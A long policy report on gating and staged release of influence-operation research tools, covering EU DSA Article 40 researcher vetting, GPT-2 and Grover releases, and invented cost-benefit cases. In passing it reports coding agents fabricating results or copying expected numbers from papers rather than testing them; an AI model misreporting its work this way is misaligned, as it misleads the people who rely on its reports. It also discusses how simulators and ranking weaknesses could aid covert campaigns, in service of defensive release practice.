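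An outsider can rarely tell whether gated data is complete. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook worked with the academic group Social Science One to share data on the links people posted. The main dataset took almost two years to arrive. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino could find an error in it only because Facebook had published a report on its most viewed content, and the figures didn't match. Facebook admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users.

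A host can also change what researchers are studying. Meta worked with outside academics on a large study of its feeds during the 2020 US election. Its staff handled the raw data, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, described this arrangement as "independence by permission". In one experiment, showing some users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking had no detectable effect on their political polarisation. Another team later pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed used for comparison. The result may not hold for the feed at other times.

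### How platforms have treated outside auditors

Researchers can get data from a platform's users without the platform's permission. In 2020 the Ad Observatory, a New York University project led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, released a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers who installed it sent the team the political adverts they saw on Facebook and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. The team could use this data to check Facebook's public library of adverts, which included much less information about targeting.

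In October 2020, weeks before the US election, Facebook told the team to stop collecting data and delete what it had, because Facebook's terms banned automated collection. The team refused. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. This also cut them off from CrowdTangle and the advert library, which hampered work that didn't use the extension.

Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which followed the Cambridge Analytica case, obliged it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook already displayed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it respected users' privacy. The FTC told Facebook in a letter that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions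 for good-faith research in the public interest.

In 2021, AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, ended a project studying Instagram after Facebook threatened further action. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports based partly on data the Center had collected from the platform. A US judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X's aim was to punish the organisation for its criticism. Few academics could afford to defend such a case, even if they won.

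A platform needs some power to stop people from collecting data about its users, as Kogan's app showed. In the NYU case, however, Facebook was the subject of the research, itself judged the privacy complaint, and controlled the researchers' other sources of data. The EU has since given some of these powers to public authorities.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the list of these services grew in August 2026 to include Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine. Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, but a national regulator has to vet them before they can get internal data.

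Each EU country has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the platform's European home country decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, which gives the deciding coordinator a non-binding opinion.

The text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, sets seven conditions for becoming a vetted researcher:

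1. The researcher is affiliated with a research organisation, such as a university.
2. The researcher is independent of commercial interests.
3. The application discloses who pays for the research.
4. The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential, and describes how.
5. The data and the period of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to it.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or the measures that platforms take against them.
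7. The researcher commits to publishing the results free of charge.

The status covers only one project. Journalists and independent fact-checkers normally can't get it, but non-profit organisations can use the route to public data. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), also called the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure and entered into force on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers may request include what individual users saw, how a platform personalises recommendations, tests of new features before launch, and records of changes to moderation systems. Researchers could use data on what individual users saw to measure a covert campaign's reach without recruiting volunteers.

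If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal order to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give researchers what they need. The coordinator then considers whether the platform has given evidence of the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards would reduce it. Commercial concerns may justify tighter access conditions, but not an automatic refusal.

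| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the application or refuse it with reasons | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with an explanation |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Mediator, at the platform's expense | Up to 40 working days |

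If every step takes the maximum time allowed, a successful applicant waits about 33 weeks, not counting holidays, extensions or court cases. The coordinator can decline mediation and isn't bound by the outcome.

The coordinator also chooses how researchers reach the data. It can require a secure environment that gives each person a separate login, records what they do and has enough computing power for the project. Before deciding, it can consult experts who have no ties to either side. The platform must supply explanatory documents such as codebooks. It can't impose its own rules on storing, refreshing or deleting the data, such as those TikTok sets for its research interface, unless the request includes them. The coordinator can later end a researcher's access, but only after an investigation and a chance for the researcher to respond.

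These rules deal with the Cambridge Analytica problem through conditions on applicants and through the secure environment. Kogan would have met the first condition, since he worked at a real university. The second might have stopped him, because his company had a contract with the consultancy. But researchers can satisfy it by signing a declaration, which a dishonest researcher would also sign. The secure environment offers better protection because it doesn't depend on the applicant's honesty. Kogan could still have written down what he learned there, but he could not easily have handed over millions of profiles.

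### The first year of vetted access

In a 2025 survey by the Irish coordinator, 103 of 116 researchers planned to apply for internal data in the first year. They expected to make 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. The coordinators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the system opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The respondents were probably keener than most researchers, but a shortfall of almost 90% against the six-month forecast suggests that many found the process harder than they had expected.

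Goanta and Iamnitchi have described one of the first refusals, which concerned a study of influence on Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden paid promotion and live streams on TikTok appeared to have given some candidates an unfair boost. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, asked for posts they couldn't reliably get through TikTok's research interface and for internal data such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened, and the Irish coordinator refused on 19 February 2026.

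The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team didn't prove its affiliation because it sent documents in a language the Irish authority doesn't use. It also said too little about its commercial independence, its security measures, why it needed the data for the period requested, and how it would publish results without exposing personal information. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how to make Article 40 work, so other applicants probably knew less than they did.

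MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the coordinator's guidance for applicants on 20 February, a day after the refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame for applying so soon. They support strict safeguards for data this sensitive. They now see an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large university can provide these staff more easily than a small one.

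By mid-September no application for internal data had succeeded. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who said that coordinators put applicants through several rounds of review before considering approval. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform, which is a particular obstacle to studying influence operations because they often use several platforms at once.

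MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), which presents a survey of 14 coordinators from 3 June to 15 July, notes that the law's daily operation also depends on national institutions, resources and coordination. The Irish coordinator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list when the system opened, so a staff shortage there could delay research across Europe.

The platforms have also argued for a narrow reading of the law, which never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined how companies used that gap when the Commission consulted on the delegated act. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, and Meta argued that it should not have to create data it didn't already have. The catalogues that platforms must publish to show researchers what data they hold also vary widely. The clothing retailer Zalando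 offered a broader range of data than Meta or Google, which mostly linked to existing datasets and interfaces.

So far the Commission has taken its strongest action on the simpler route, which gives access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. The other €80 million was for its paid verification badges and its advert library. X's later decision to publish its ranking weights doesn't replace this access, because the weights don't show which posts people saw. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission opened a wider review of the law on 4 December 2026. The review gives researchers a chance to report the delays.

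### Vetting for privacy and vetting for misuse

These programmes control access to data about platforms and their users. Their designers wanted to let outsiders scrutinise powerful companies while protecting privacy and trade secrets. None was designed to keep attack methods from people who would use them.

The difference is clearest in the seventh condition of Article 40, which requires vetted researchers to commit to publishing their results, limited only by the rights and interests of the platform's users under data protection law. None of the seven conditions covers what a reader could do with the findings. Suppose a team discovers from internal data that an easily faked signal lifts posts in a feed. The platform can raise a security concern before the team gets access, but the article gives it no veto over the paper. That is right for a law meant to expose platforms' failures, but the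 team still has to decide how to report the weakness and when to publish.

Someone who controls access to a simulator or a set of scored conversations has almost the opposite problem from a platform, because most of the findings are already public and the danger lies in the tool itself. Necessity and proportionality remain useful tests, since an applicant who needs twenty conversations shouldn't receive 19,000. Academic affiliation is much less useful, because it shows where someone works but not what they will do with a persuasion model. A host that copies the Article 40 checklist would ask a lot about data protection and very little about misuse. It should also ask who else would benefit from the work and how the applicant would handle any result that would help an influence campaign.

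Platform research-access programmes provide little evidence that vetting prevents misuse. There are no well-known cases of a vetted researcher passing data from the Twitter consortium or the Meta Content Library to an influence campaign, but few people had access and nobody tested the vetting with fake applicants. A host could easily run such a test by asking a colleague to apply under an invented identity.

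### Lessons for someone gating their own tool

**Whoever controls access should be independent of anyone the research could embarrass.** Facebook's treatment of the NYU team shows what can happen when the subject of a study controls access. The Meta Content Library is better because the University of Michigan vets applicants, but Meta still controls the contents. A developer who gives a tool to an archive should hand over everything needed to run it and let the archive keep a fixed copy of each version, with a record of changes, so that later improvements can't quietly alter the version critics are testing. The developer should also publish summary figures from the restricted material so that outside researchers can notice if part of it is missing, as Giglietto did with Facebook's data.

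Vetting by an independent gatekeeper can still be slow, as it has been in Ireland. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) concluded from a pilot that an independent intermediary can make vetting much simpler, but only if timelines are realistic.

A host should publish its criteria before accepting applications, and it could add an invented application that would succeed. The example would also help dishonest applicants, so the host should keep secret the questions it will ask referees or ask on a video call. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team lost months partly over the language of its documents. A host should check within a few days that an application is complete, return a faulty one for correction, and formally refuse only for problems of substance.

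The Irish coordinator decided the Dutch team's case in about the 80 working days allowed, but the team still did not get access. A host that measures only the time to a decision can meet every deadline without admitting anyone. It should therefore publish how long applicants wait until they can use the tool, and how many have reached that point.

**Objectors should give reasons and offer an alternative.** A platform or government may ask the host to refuse a particular user. With little change, the delegated act's three tests would work for these requests: the evidence for the danger, the likelihood and severity of harm, and how far the safeguards already reduce it. The host should also limit its own inspection of results to specific items, such as fitted settings or passages from private conversations. Otherwise, inspection could become a way to delay criticism, which was the worry about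 TikTok's demand to see papers early.

The host may lose interest. Twitter's consortium ended because the company changed owners, and CrowdTangle declined for three years inside Meta before it closed. An endowment, like the one that pays for the IBBIS scheme, protects against lack of money but not against neglect. The agreement with the host should therefore require the material to move to the second archive if the host shows a specified, measurable sign of neglect, such as missing most of its deadlines for six months. It should also require a year's notice of closure so teams can finish their projects.

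The developer needs to decide in advance what happens if no host remains. It can make outdated simulator settings public, but the agreement should require scored conversations to be destroyed, because they stay sensitive for longer. Before they are destroyed, each team that uses them should deposit its analysis code and summary results in a public archive, since those may be the only evidence left for anyone who wants to question its conclusions.

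## Publishing in parts or in stages, and changing course later

Most of a release needs no access restrictions, but a developer can still publish it in a safer form or at a safer time. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) warn in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* that these choices are hard to reverse. They call this the "access ratchet": once a tool is easy to get and people have found it useful, restricting access again is difficult.

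### What to cut, and what each cut costs

| What the developer publishes | What science loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Results without prompts | Nobody can check what the researchers told the model | The prompts are still in the code or logs, or someone writes similar ones |
| Tests on invented topics in place of live political ones | Some confidence that the result holds for subjects people already care about | A user swaps in a real topic |
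| Code that runs only inside the simulation | Very little | Someone writes the missing connection to a platform |
| Summary data in place of transcripts | Any chance to recheck how the researchers classified the text | Small groups in the tables identify people |
| Everything, but after an election | Time, and voters lose a warning | Another vote is always coming, or the material leaks |
| Everything, under a licence that forbids some uses | Reuse by projects that accept only unrestricted licences | Covert operators ignore it |

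Withholding the prompts looks like the worst trade-off. Without the prompts in the appendix, readers of the 50-agent simulator study couldn't have discovered that one group of agents had been told to coordinate. If a prompt contains something an attacker couldn't write, the developer can redact that passage and leave in every difference between the experimental settings.

Nobody starts with an opinion about a made-up candidate, so any change in opinion must come from the campaign. Using invented topics also keeps ready-made falsehoods about real people out of the release. But it doesn't stop anyone from reusing the tool, since replacing a name takes seconds.

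Summary tables can reveal individual participants' results. Suppose one table shows that 12 participants from a small town moved 10 points on average, and another shows that the 11 who returned for a follow-up had originally moved 7. The totals are 120 and 77, so the person who dropped out moved 43 points. A neighbour who knows who dropped out can then work out how far a chatbot swayed them. The developer should leave out small groups and check for overlaps between tables.

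A delay until after an election protects only that election. It makes sense for a tool fitted to one country's voters, but a general simulator would be delayed indefinitely, because some country is nearly always about to vote. The delay also has to give someone time to reduce the risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised this objection to OpenAI in 2019, arguing that no company could repair the public's vulnerability to fake text, so waiting would not by itself reduce the risk.

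Licences have a similar weakness. VentureBeat describes how researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM created Responsible AI Licenses, which try to restrict harmful uses of a model by legal means. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use, yet in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had used a Llama model to build a military tool. Meta could only say that the use was unauthorised. A licence may deter a public relations firm that can be found and has a business to protect, and it gives websites grounds to remove copies of a model, but it won't deter a covert operator.

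Other people's releases can also defeat a careful choice of which parts to withhold. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem. One team might publish a simulator with made-up settings while another publishes measurements of how real audiences react, and a reader could combine the two into the calibrated tool that neither team wanted to release.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

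The best-documented attempt to publish in stages began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full version over fears of malicious use and released a much smaller one. Larger versions followed over nearly nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) | What came with it |
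|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the larger models' output and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing with other organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and studied what the models could do. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how staff monitored online forums and sorted possible misusers into three tiers, from low-skilled amateurs to well-funded groups such as state operations. According to OpenAI, four universities and research centres also studied the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model under agreements.

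The partners' results informed the last step. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found a reason for caution when they managed to train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions.

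OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own. Suppose a platform screens a million articles, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written articles and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, about ten flags in eleven would be correct.

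By November, OpenAI had found forum discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Meanwhile, outsiders were rebuilding the model. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month the two master's students at Brown published their copy. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before. Their emails to OpenAI didn't help, and they had to guess how the company had cleaned its training text, but their copy scored about as well as the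 original on most tests.

Connor Leahy, who described himself as a curious hacker, had also trained a full-size model. He planned to publish it but decided not to, in support of responsible release. According to *Addendum*, his evaluation, the copy matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. A withheld model can therefore be easy to imitate but hard to match in performance, and someone without a good test might not notice the difference.

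### The critics on both sides

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing GPT-2 in full in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies such as bombs, which harm people whatever they believe, from deceptive ones, which lose much of their power once people know about them. He argued that Photoshop did little damage to society because everyone knows photographs can be fake. He thought withholding GPT-2 would hurt research, and he would accept at most a short delay with a fixed date.

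Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was less worried about long fake articles than about thousands of short, varied comments that would make a position look popular. He argued that people can't stop relying on written conversation as easily as they can learn to distrust photographs, and that requiring everyone to prove their identity would end online anonymity. He wanted non-profit researchers to have access to the model under contract. He expected someone to publish a copy within months, and valued OpenAI's decision to withhold it partly because it would push lawmakers to act.

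Later evidence supports Zelikman on one point. In the political persuasion experiments described earlier, people could hardly tell which of a chatbot's claims were false, and knowing in general that AI can mislead doesn't help them identify those claims. But Zhang was right that other groups would soon have the technology.

Others objected to how OpenAI had presented the decision. EFF pointed out that journalists could try the full model while academics couldn't, and that the company listed dangers without a proper risk assessment. Oren Etzioni, whose institute adopted a staged release for Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "all the fanfare". Crootof (2019) warned in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that a company could cite security as cover for its own interests. She suggested that developers publish their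 reasons and what the system can do, so that others can judge whether the danger is credible.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of its GPT-2 release. OpenAI had described the release as too cautious, but Brundage saw it as an early example of the gradual approach the company says it follows now.

GPT-2 caused no known serious harm, but the staged release may have had little to do with that. A copy of the largest version was public about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original, and the model may have been too weak to help anyone much. The stages did produce measurements that a single release would not have, and they gave other developers a precedent. By 2024, training a copy of the smallest version cost about $20 (Willison 2024), and training the full version cost several hundred dollars.

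### Grover and the case for releasing a generator

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington made a more specific argument for openness, concluding that defenders need access to strong generators. They built Grover, a model that wrote whole news articles on request. People rated propaganda it had rewritten as more trustworthy than the original, at 2.42 against 2.19 out of 3. After training on 5,000 examples, the best existing detector of Grover's articles was right 73% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A version of Grover trained as a detector was right 92% of the time.

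Detection accuracy depends on the detector's size. Against text from the largest Grover, a detector built on the largest Grover was 91.6% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the middle size and 71.3% for the smallest. Defenders therefore need a model about as large as the attacker's, as well as samples of the attacker's output. When detectors were trained on only 16 to 256 examples from the largest model, their accuracy stayed near 50%. Adding text from a smaller Grover to the training data raised it to around 78%.

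The team was more cautious in practice than in its argument. It published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers called vetting the applicants slow and "far from ideal", because his group had made up the rules alone. He also doubted that serious adversaries would use Grover when they could afford to train a larger model.

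Influence campaigns no longer need to train their own models, which has weakened the argument for detection. A detector built on one generator works best on that generator, and campaigns can now choose among many. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool for spotting AI-written text, but it caught only 26% of that text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. Machine writing is also a poorer sign of deception than it was in 2019, since hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots for ordinary letters and posts.

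For influence research, the equivalent argument is that releasing a simulator helps platforms detect campaigns. This argument is stronger than the one about text, because platforms can look for accounts that act together whichever model writes the posts. But Grover's results suggest that a simulator trains a good detector only if simulated campaigns behave like real ones. Before promising that release will help defenders, the developer should train a detector on simulated campaigns and test it on archives of real campaigns that platforms have removed.

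### Can AI agents rebuild withheld code?

Withholding code used to delay misuse because people had to write their own version. AI agents can now write software from a paper's description, so the value of withholding code depends on how well agents can reproduce it.

Agents are good at running code that already exists. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original code and data behind 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and had them try to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of them and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code repaired missing packages and broken file paths without help.

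Agents do much worse when parts are missing. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce the central result of each of 100 machine learning papers from a 2025 conference, using whatever had been released with each paper. The table shows the best agent's success rate in each group.

| What the papers' authors had released | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 41% |
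| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it from the paper | 15% |

The agents' failure rate of about 85% overstates how much protection withholding code gives. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The agents also gave up early. In failed attempts they used an average of 29% of their computing budget, and a person who told them to keep going would probably get further. Most importantly, the agents had to match a published number within a set tolerance, while someone planning a covert campaign only needs a simulator that runs. The 50-agent simulator described earlier is also simpler software than many of the systems in this test.

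An attacker would still have trouble knowing how well the rebuilt tool worked. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, cites work by Chen and colleagues that found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised this every time without the original paper, but only 63.3% of the time with it, because agents tended to take the expected number from the text. An operator who gives an agent a paper on campaign simulators could likewise get a tool that appears to confirm the paper's findings without having tested them.

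This changes the estimate for code most. In the invented simulator example, posting the code raised each of forty firms' chance of having such a tool from 20% to 50%, which added 240 units of misuse. If agents give each firm a 45% chance even without a release, posting the code adds only 40 × 0.05 × 20 = 40 units. The defensive gain also shrinks, because platforms' engineers have the same agents, but the case for withholding the code is much weaker.

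Agents can't recreate the parts that came from the world, such as scored conversations with real people or an old feed. They can guess a simulator's settings but can't fit them to real audiences without records of how those audiences behaved. Replicating social science often means collecting new data, and *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a set of 39 replications in the social and behavioural sciences, leaves agents to find the data themselves. Validation also has to come from the world, and it is scarce because it takes volunteers, money and months.

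A developer should therefore be more willing to publish code and more careful about publishing fitted settings, whether in a file or in the paper's text. Leaving out the settings file doesn't withhold the values if the appendix lists them.

### Watching for misuse

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but how informative that is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Suppose five groups misuse a tool and the developer has a 10% chance of noticing each one. The chance of noticing none of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. Six months without a detected case is therefore weak evidence that no misuse has happened, and the developer should say how hard anyone looked for it.

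A small research team can't monitor criminal forums, but it can look for misuse elsewhere with little effort. It can search for the tool's name among sellers of followers and fake engagement, check public copies of its code for added connections to live platforms, and read the questions people ask about the software. It can also put a harmless invented name or phrase in the default settings and search for it on social media. This can reveal careless operators who leave the defaults unchanged, but skilled operators will remove it. AI companies and platforms publish reports on campaigns they have caught, and their investigators may say whether they have seen the tool if asked.

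People who spot misuse need somewhere to report it. A student's email address stops working after graduation, so the contact should be a shared address at the university or archive, with a named deputy and a promised reply time. Reports should be private, because a public complaint about a successful attack would publicize the attack. People targeted by a campaign may not know the tool's name, so the reporting page should ask for examples and dates, not proof of which software produced them.

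Each version of the tool should have a number, a date and a note on what changed and which published results the change affects. Critics can then tell whether they tested the same version as the authors. Notes on safety problems need more care, because readers who see "Removed the file of working prompts" know which old version to look for, and the deleted file usually stays in the repository's history. The developer should first remove the file from the history and ask the archive to restrict older versions, then describe the change in general terms.

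### Deciding in advance when to widen or withdraw

OpenAI said in August 2019 that malicious use or a partner's findings could change its plan, but it named no thresholds. A developer who sets conditions for changing course before the first stage is less likely to explain away bad news later. The intervals below are judgement calls.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Six months pass, outside testers find no new danger, and a defender or critic asks for the next part | Releases it |
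| Another team publishes something equally useful to attackers | Reviews the withheld part within a month, since holding it back may protect little |
| An investigator links a campaign to the tool | Pauses further stages, tells the platforms and publishes signs that help people recognise the campaign |
| A file turns out to contain personal data or an unfixed ranking weakness | Removes it the same day and tells everyone known to have a copy |
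| Nobody is left to monitor the tool or answer reports | Releases nothing further |

Releasing a tool in stages produces useful evidence only when each stage resembles the next. GPT-2's versions differed in size, so Cornell's ratings of one version helped predict the next. A simulator with made-up settings is a different tool from one fitted to real audiences, and a year without incidents involving the first would provide almost no evidence about the second. The developer could instead release the fitted simulator in stages, starting with one country's data from several years ago.

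Withdrawal is the weakest of these measures. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, many of whom had never agreed to take part. At about the same time, Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a person recognition dataset made from video of more than 2,000 people on its campus. Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues at Princeton later examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these datasets or a third one. They found that researchers had gone on using both withdrawn datasets, often through cleaned or relabelled copies hosted by other people. Some may not have known about the withdrawal, because the original pages had disappeared without a clear explanation.

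Those were academics with known names and employers, and they had little reason to hide what they were using. A covert operator who has downloaded a persuasion dataset has no reason to delete it. Withdrawal can still make the material harder for newcomers to find, and it lets journals question papers that use it. To help with this, the developer should leave a page at the original address that gives the date and reason for the withdrawal, asks people to delete their copies, and names any derived versions without linking to them.

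## Three release decisions worked through

The three teams in this section are invented, and so are their tools and all the numbers in their estimates, except figures taken from a named study. Harm is measured in the same unit as before, one small campaign that few people notice. Each team shows its plan to a panel of seven outside reviewers, who hold back any part that three or more of them object to.

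### A simulator that ranks campaign tactics

A university team has simulated a social network of 20,000 AI agents, tried 12 campaign tactics on it, and ranked them by how many re-shares each got from ordinary agents. The agents, their connections and all the settings are made up. The engine is the unusual part. It took two programmers a year to write and finishes a run in ten minutes on one machine, while the 50-agent simulator described earlier needs about 50 hours. With the new engine, a firm that sells covert campaigns could try about a thousand variants a week.

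The team assumes that 100 operators might act on the paper but only 30 firms could run the engine. It also assumes that there are 12 defenders (five platform security teams and seven research groups) and that each working countermeasure would prevent 50 units of harm over two years.

| Part | Added misuse if public (assumed) | Defensive gain if public (assumed) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and method | 100 × 0.05 × 1 = 5 | 12 × 0.02 × 50 = 12 | Open |
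| Prompts, made-up settings, records of the runs | 100 × 0.02 × 1 = 2 | 12 × 0.02 × 50 = 12 | Open |
| Engine | 30 × 0.30 × 5 = 45 | 12 × 0.05 × 50 = 30 | Hosted by a university archive |

Registered users can run the 12 tactics on the archive's servers, and approved projects can also add their own tactics and read the source code. If all 12 defenders use the engine there, the gain stays at 30. If one firm gets access under a false identity, its chance of having such an engine rises from 15% to 100%, which adds 0.85 × 5, or about 4 units.

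The team has no flaw to report, because a tactic that works on invented agents isn't a weakness in any platform. It still sends the draft to platform security teams 30 days before publication and asks whether they have seen the top-ranked tactics in use. If a platform confirms that one of them works on its real feed, the team has found a ranking weakness, and the 90-day timetable starts for that tactic.

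Reviewers would probably question most whether the ranking is real. The simulator study by Orlando and colleagues shows how easily the order of close results can change. In its October 2025 version, with three runs per setting, the operators' network was equally dense (0.89) whether they only knew their teammates or also planned together. With ten runs, density was 0.90 when they only knew their teammates and 0.87 when they also planned together. Re-share counts can also mislead. Ordinary agents re-shared more of the better-organised operators' posts, but they didn't comment more, and the mix of agents who responded was no more diverse. The invented team should therefore also measure how many different agents each tactic reached, and put tactics with overlapping results in the same band.

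Whether to host the engine depends on how hard it is to rebuild. The two sides balance if publication raises each firm's chance of having an engine by 20 percentage points, since 30 × 0.20 × 5 = 30. If an AI agent could rebuild it from the paper in a day, nearly every firm that wanted an engine would have one, so publication might raise the chance only from 95% to 97%. The defenders could rebuild it too, so their change would shrink from 5 points to 1.

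- Added misuse: 30 × 0.02 × 5 = 3
- Defensive gain: 12 × 0.01 × 50 = 6

The team would now post the engine, which would also save the archive the cost of hosting it. This decision assumes that a coding agent can rebuild the engine from the paper. The team can check that before the panel meets by giving an agent the draft paper and a day to work. The draft should leave out three of the 12 results, because agents tend to copy expected numbers from the text. If the rebuilt engine gets those three right, the team publishes its own. Otherwise it repeats the test every six months with the newest agent. A comparable engine from another group would also be a reason to publish.

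An advocate of full publication could argue that the simulation engine may contain errors, and that readers who can't inspect its code have to trust the ranking. Access to the source code on the archive's servers answers most of this objection, but not for critics whom the archive turns away. The opposite objection is that the ranking is the dangerous part, since an operator who has read that one tactic beats another doesn't need to simulate anything. The team can reply that the audience was simulated and that experienced operators have better evidence. But that reply also weakens the team's own case, because a ranking that is unreliable for attackers is unreliable for defenders too. The best remaining reason to publish the ranking is that other scientists can then check it, so the team should present it as a claim to test.

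### A ranking weakness eight weeks before an election

In this invented case, a second team runs an audit tool with 60 test accounts on one large platform. That is a realistic size. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes an audit with 25 accounts, and EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes one with four, during Romania's 2025 presidential campaign. Fifty-six days before a national election in an EU country, the team discovers that new accounts can easily produce a signal that gets posts into strangers' feeds. It has seen no campaign using the signal.

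The release contains the finding, the method, the exact signal, the code that runs the accounts, and records of what appeared in their feeds. The urgent question is what to say about the signal before the vote. The team assumes that 25 campaigns are trying to influence the election, that each would cause 8 units of harm if it had the signal, and that a timely fix would prevent all of that harm.

| Choice on day 0 | Campaigns that get the signal before the vote (assumed) | Chance of no fix in time (assumed) | Expected harm |
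|---|---|---|---|
| Private report only | 10% | 50% | 25 × 0.10 × 8 × 0.50 = 10 |
| Private report and a public warning that leaves out the signal | 25% | 40% | 25 × 0.25 × 8 × 0.40 = 20 |
| Publish everything | 60% | 30% | 25 × 0.60 × 8 × 0.30 = 36 |

The team chooses the private report. The 10% is the most doubtful figure, because it depends on few campaigns finding the signal by themselves. If it were above 20% and the other figures stayed the same, the public warning would be better. A platform that publishes its ranking code could easily be in that position, as Twitter was in 2023 with coordinated blocking.

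#### Whom the team tells, and when

The team sends the report to the platform on day 0. Some companies have a channel for this kind of problem. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, offer up to $13,337 for reports of ways to manipulate a rating with fake activity. According to the rules, such risks are often part of a useful feature that should be protected rather than removed, so the team asks for a temporary limit, such as ignoring the signal from accounts less than a month old until after the election.

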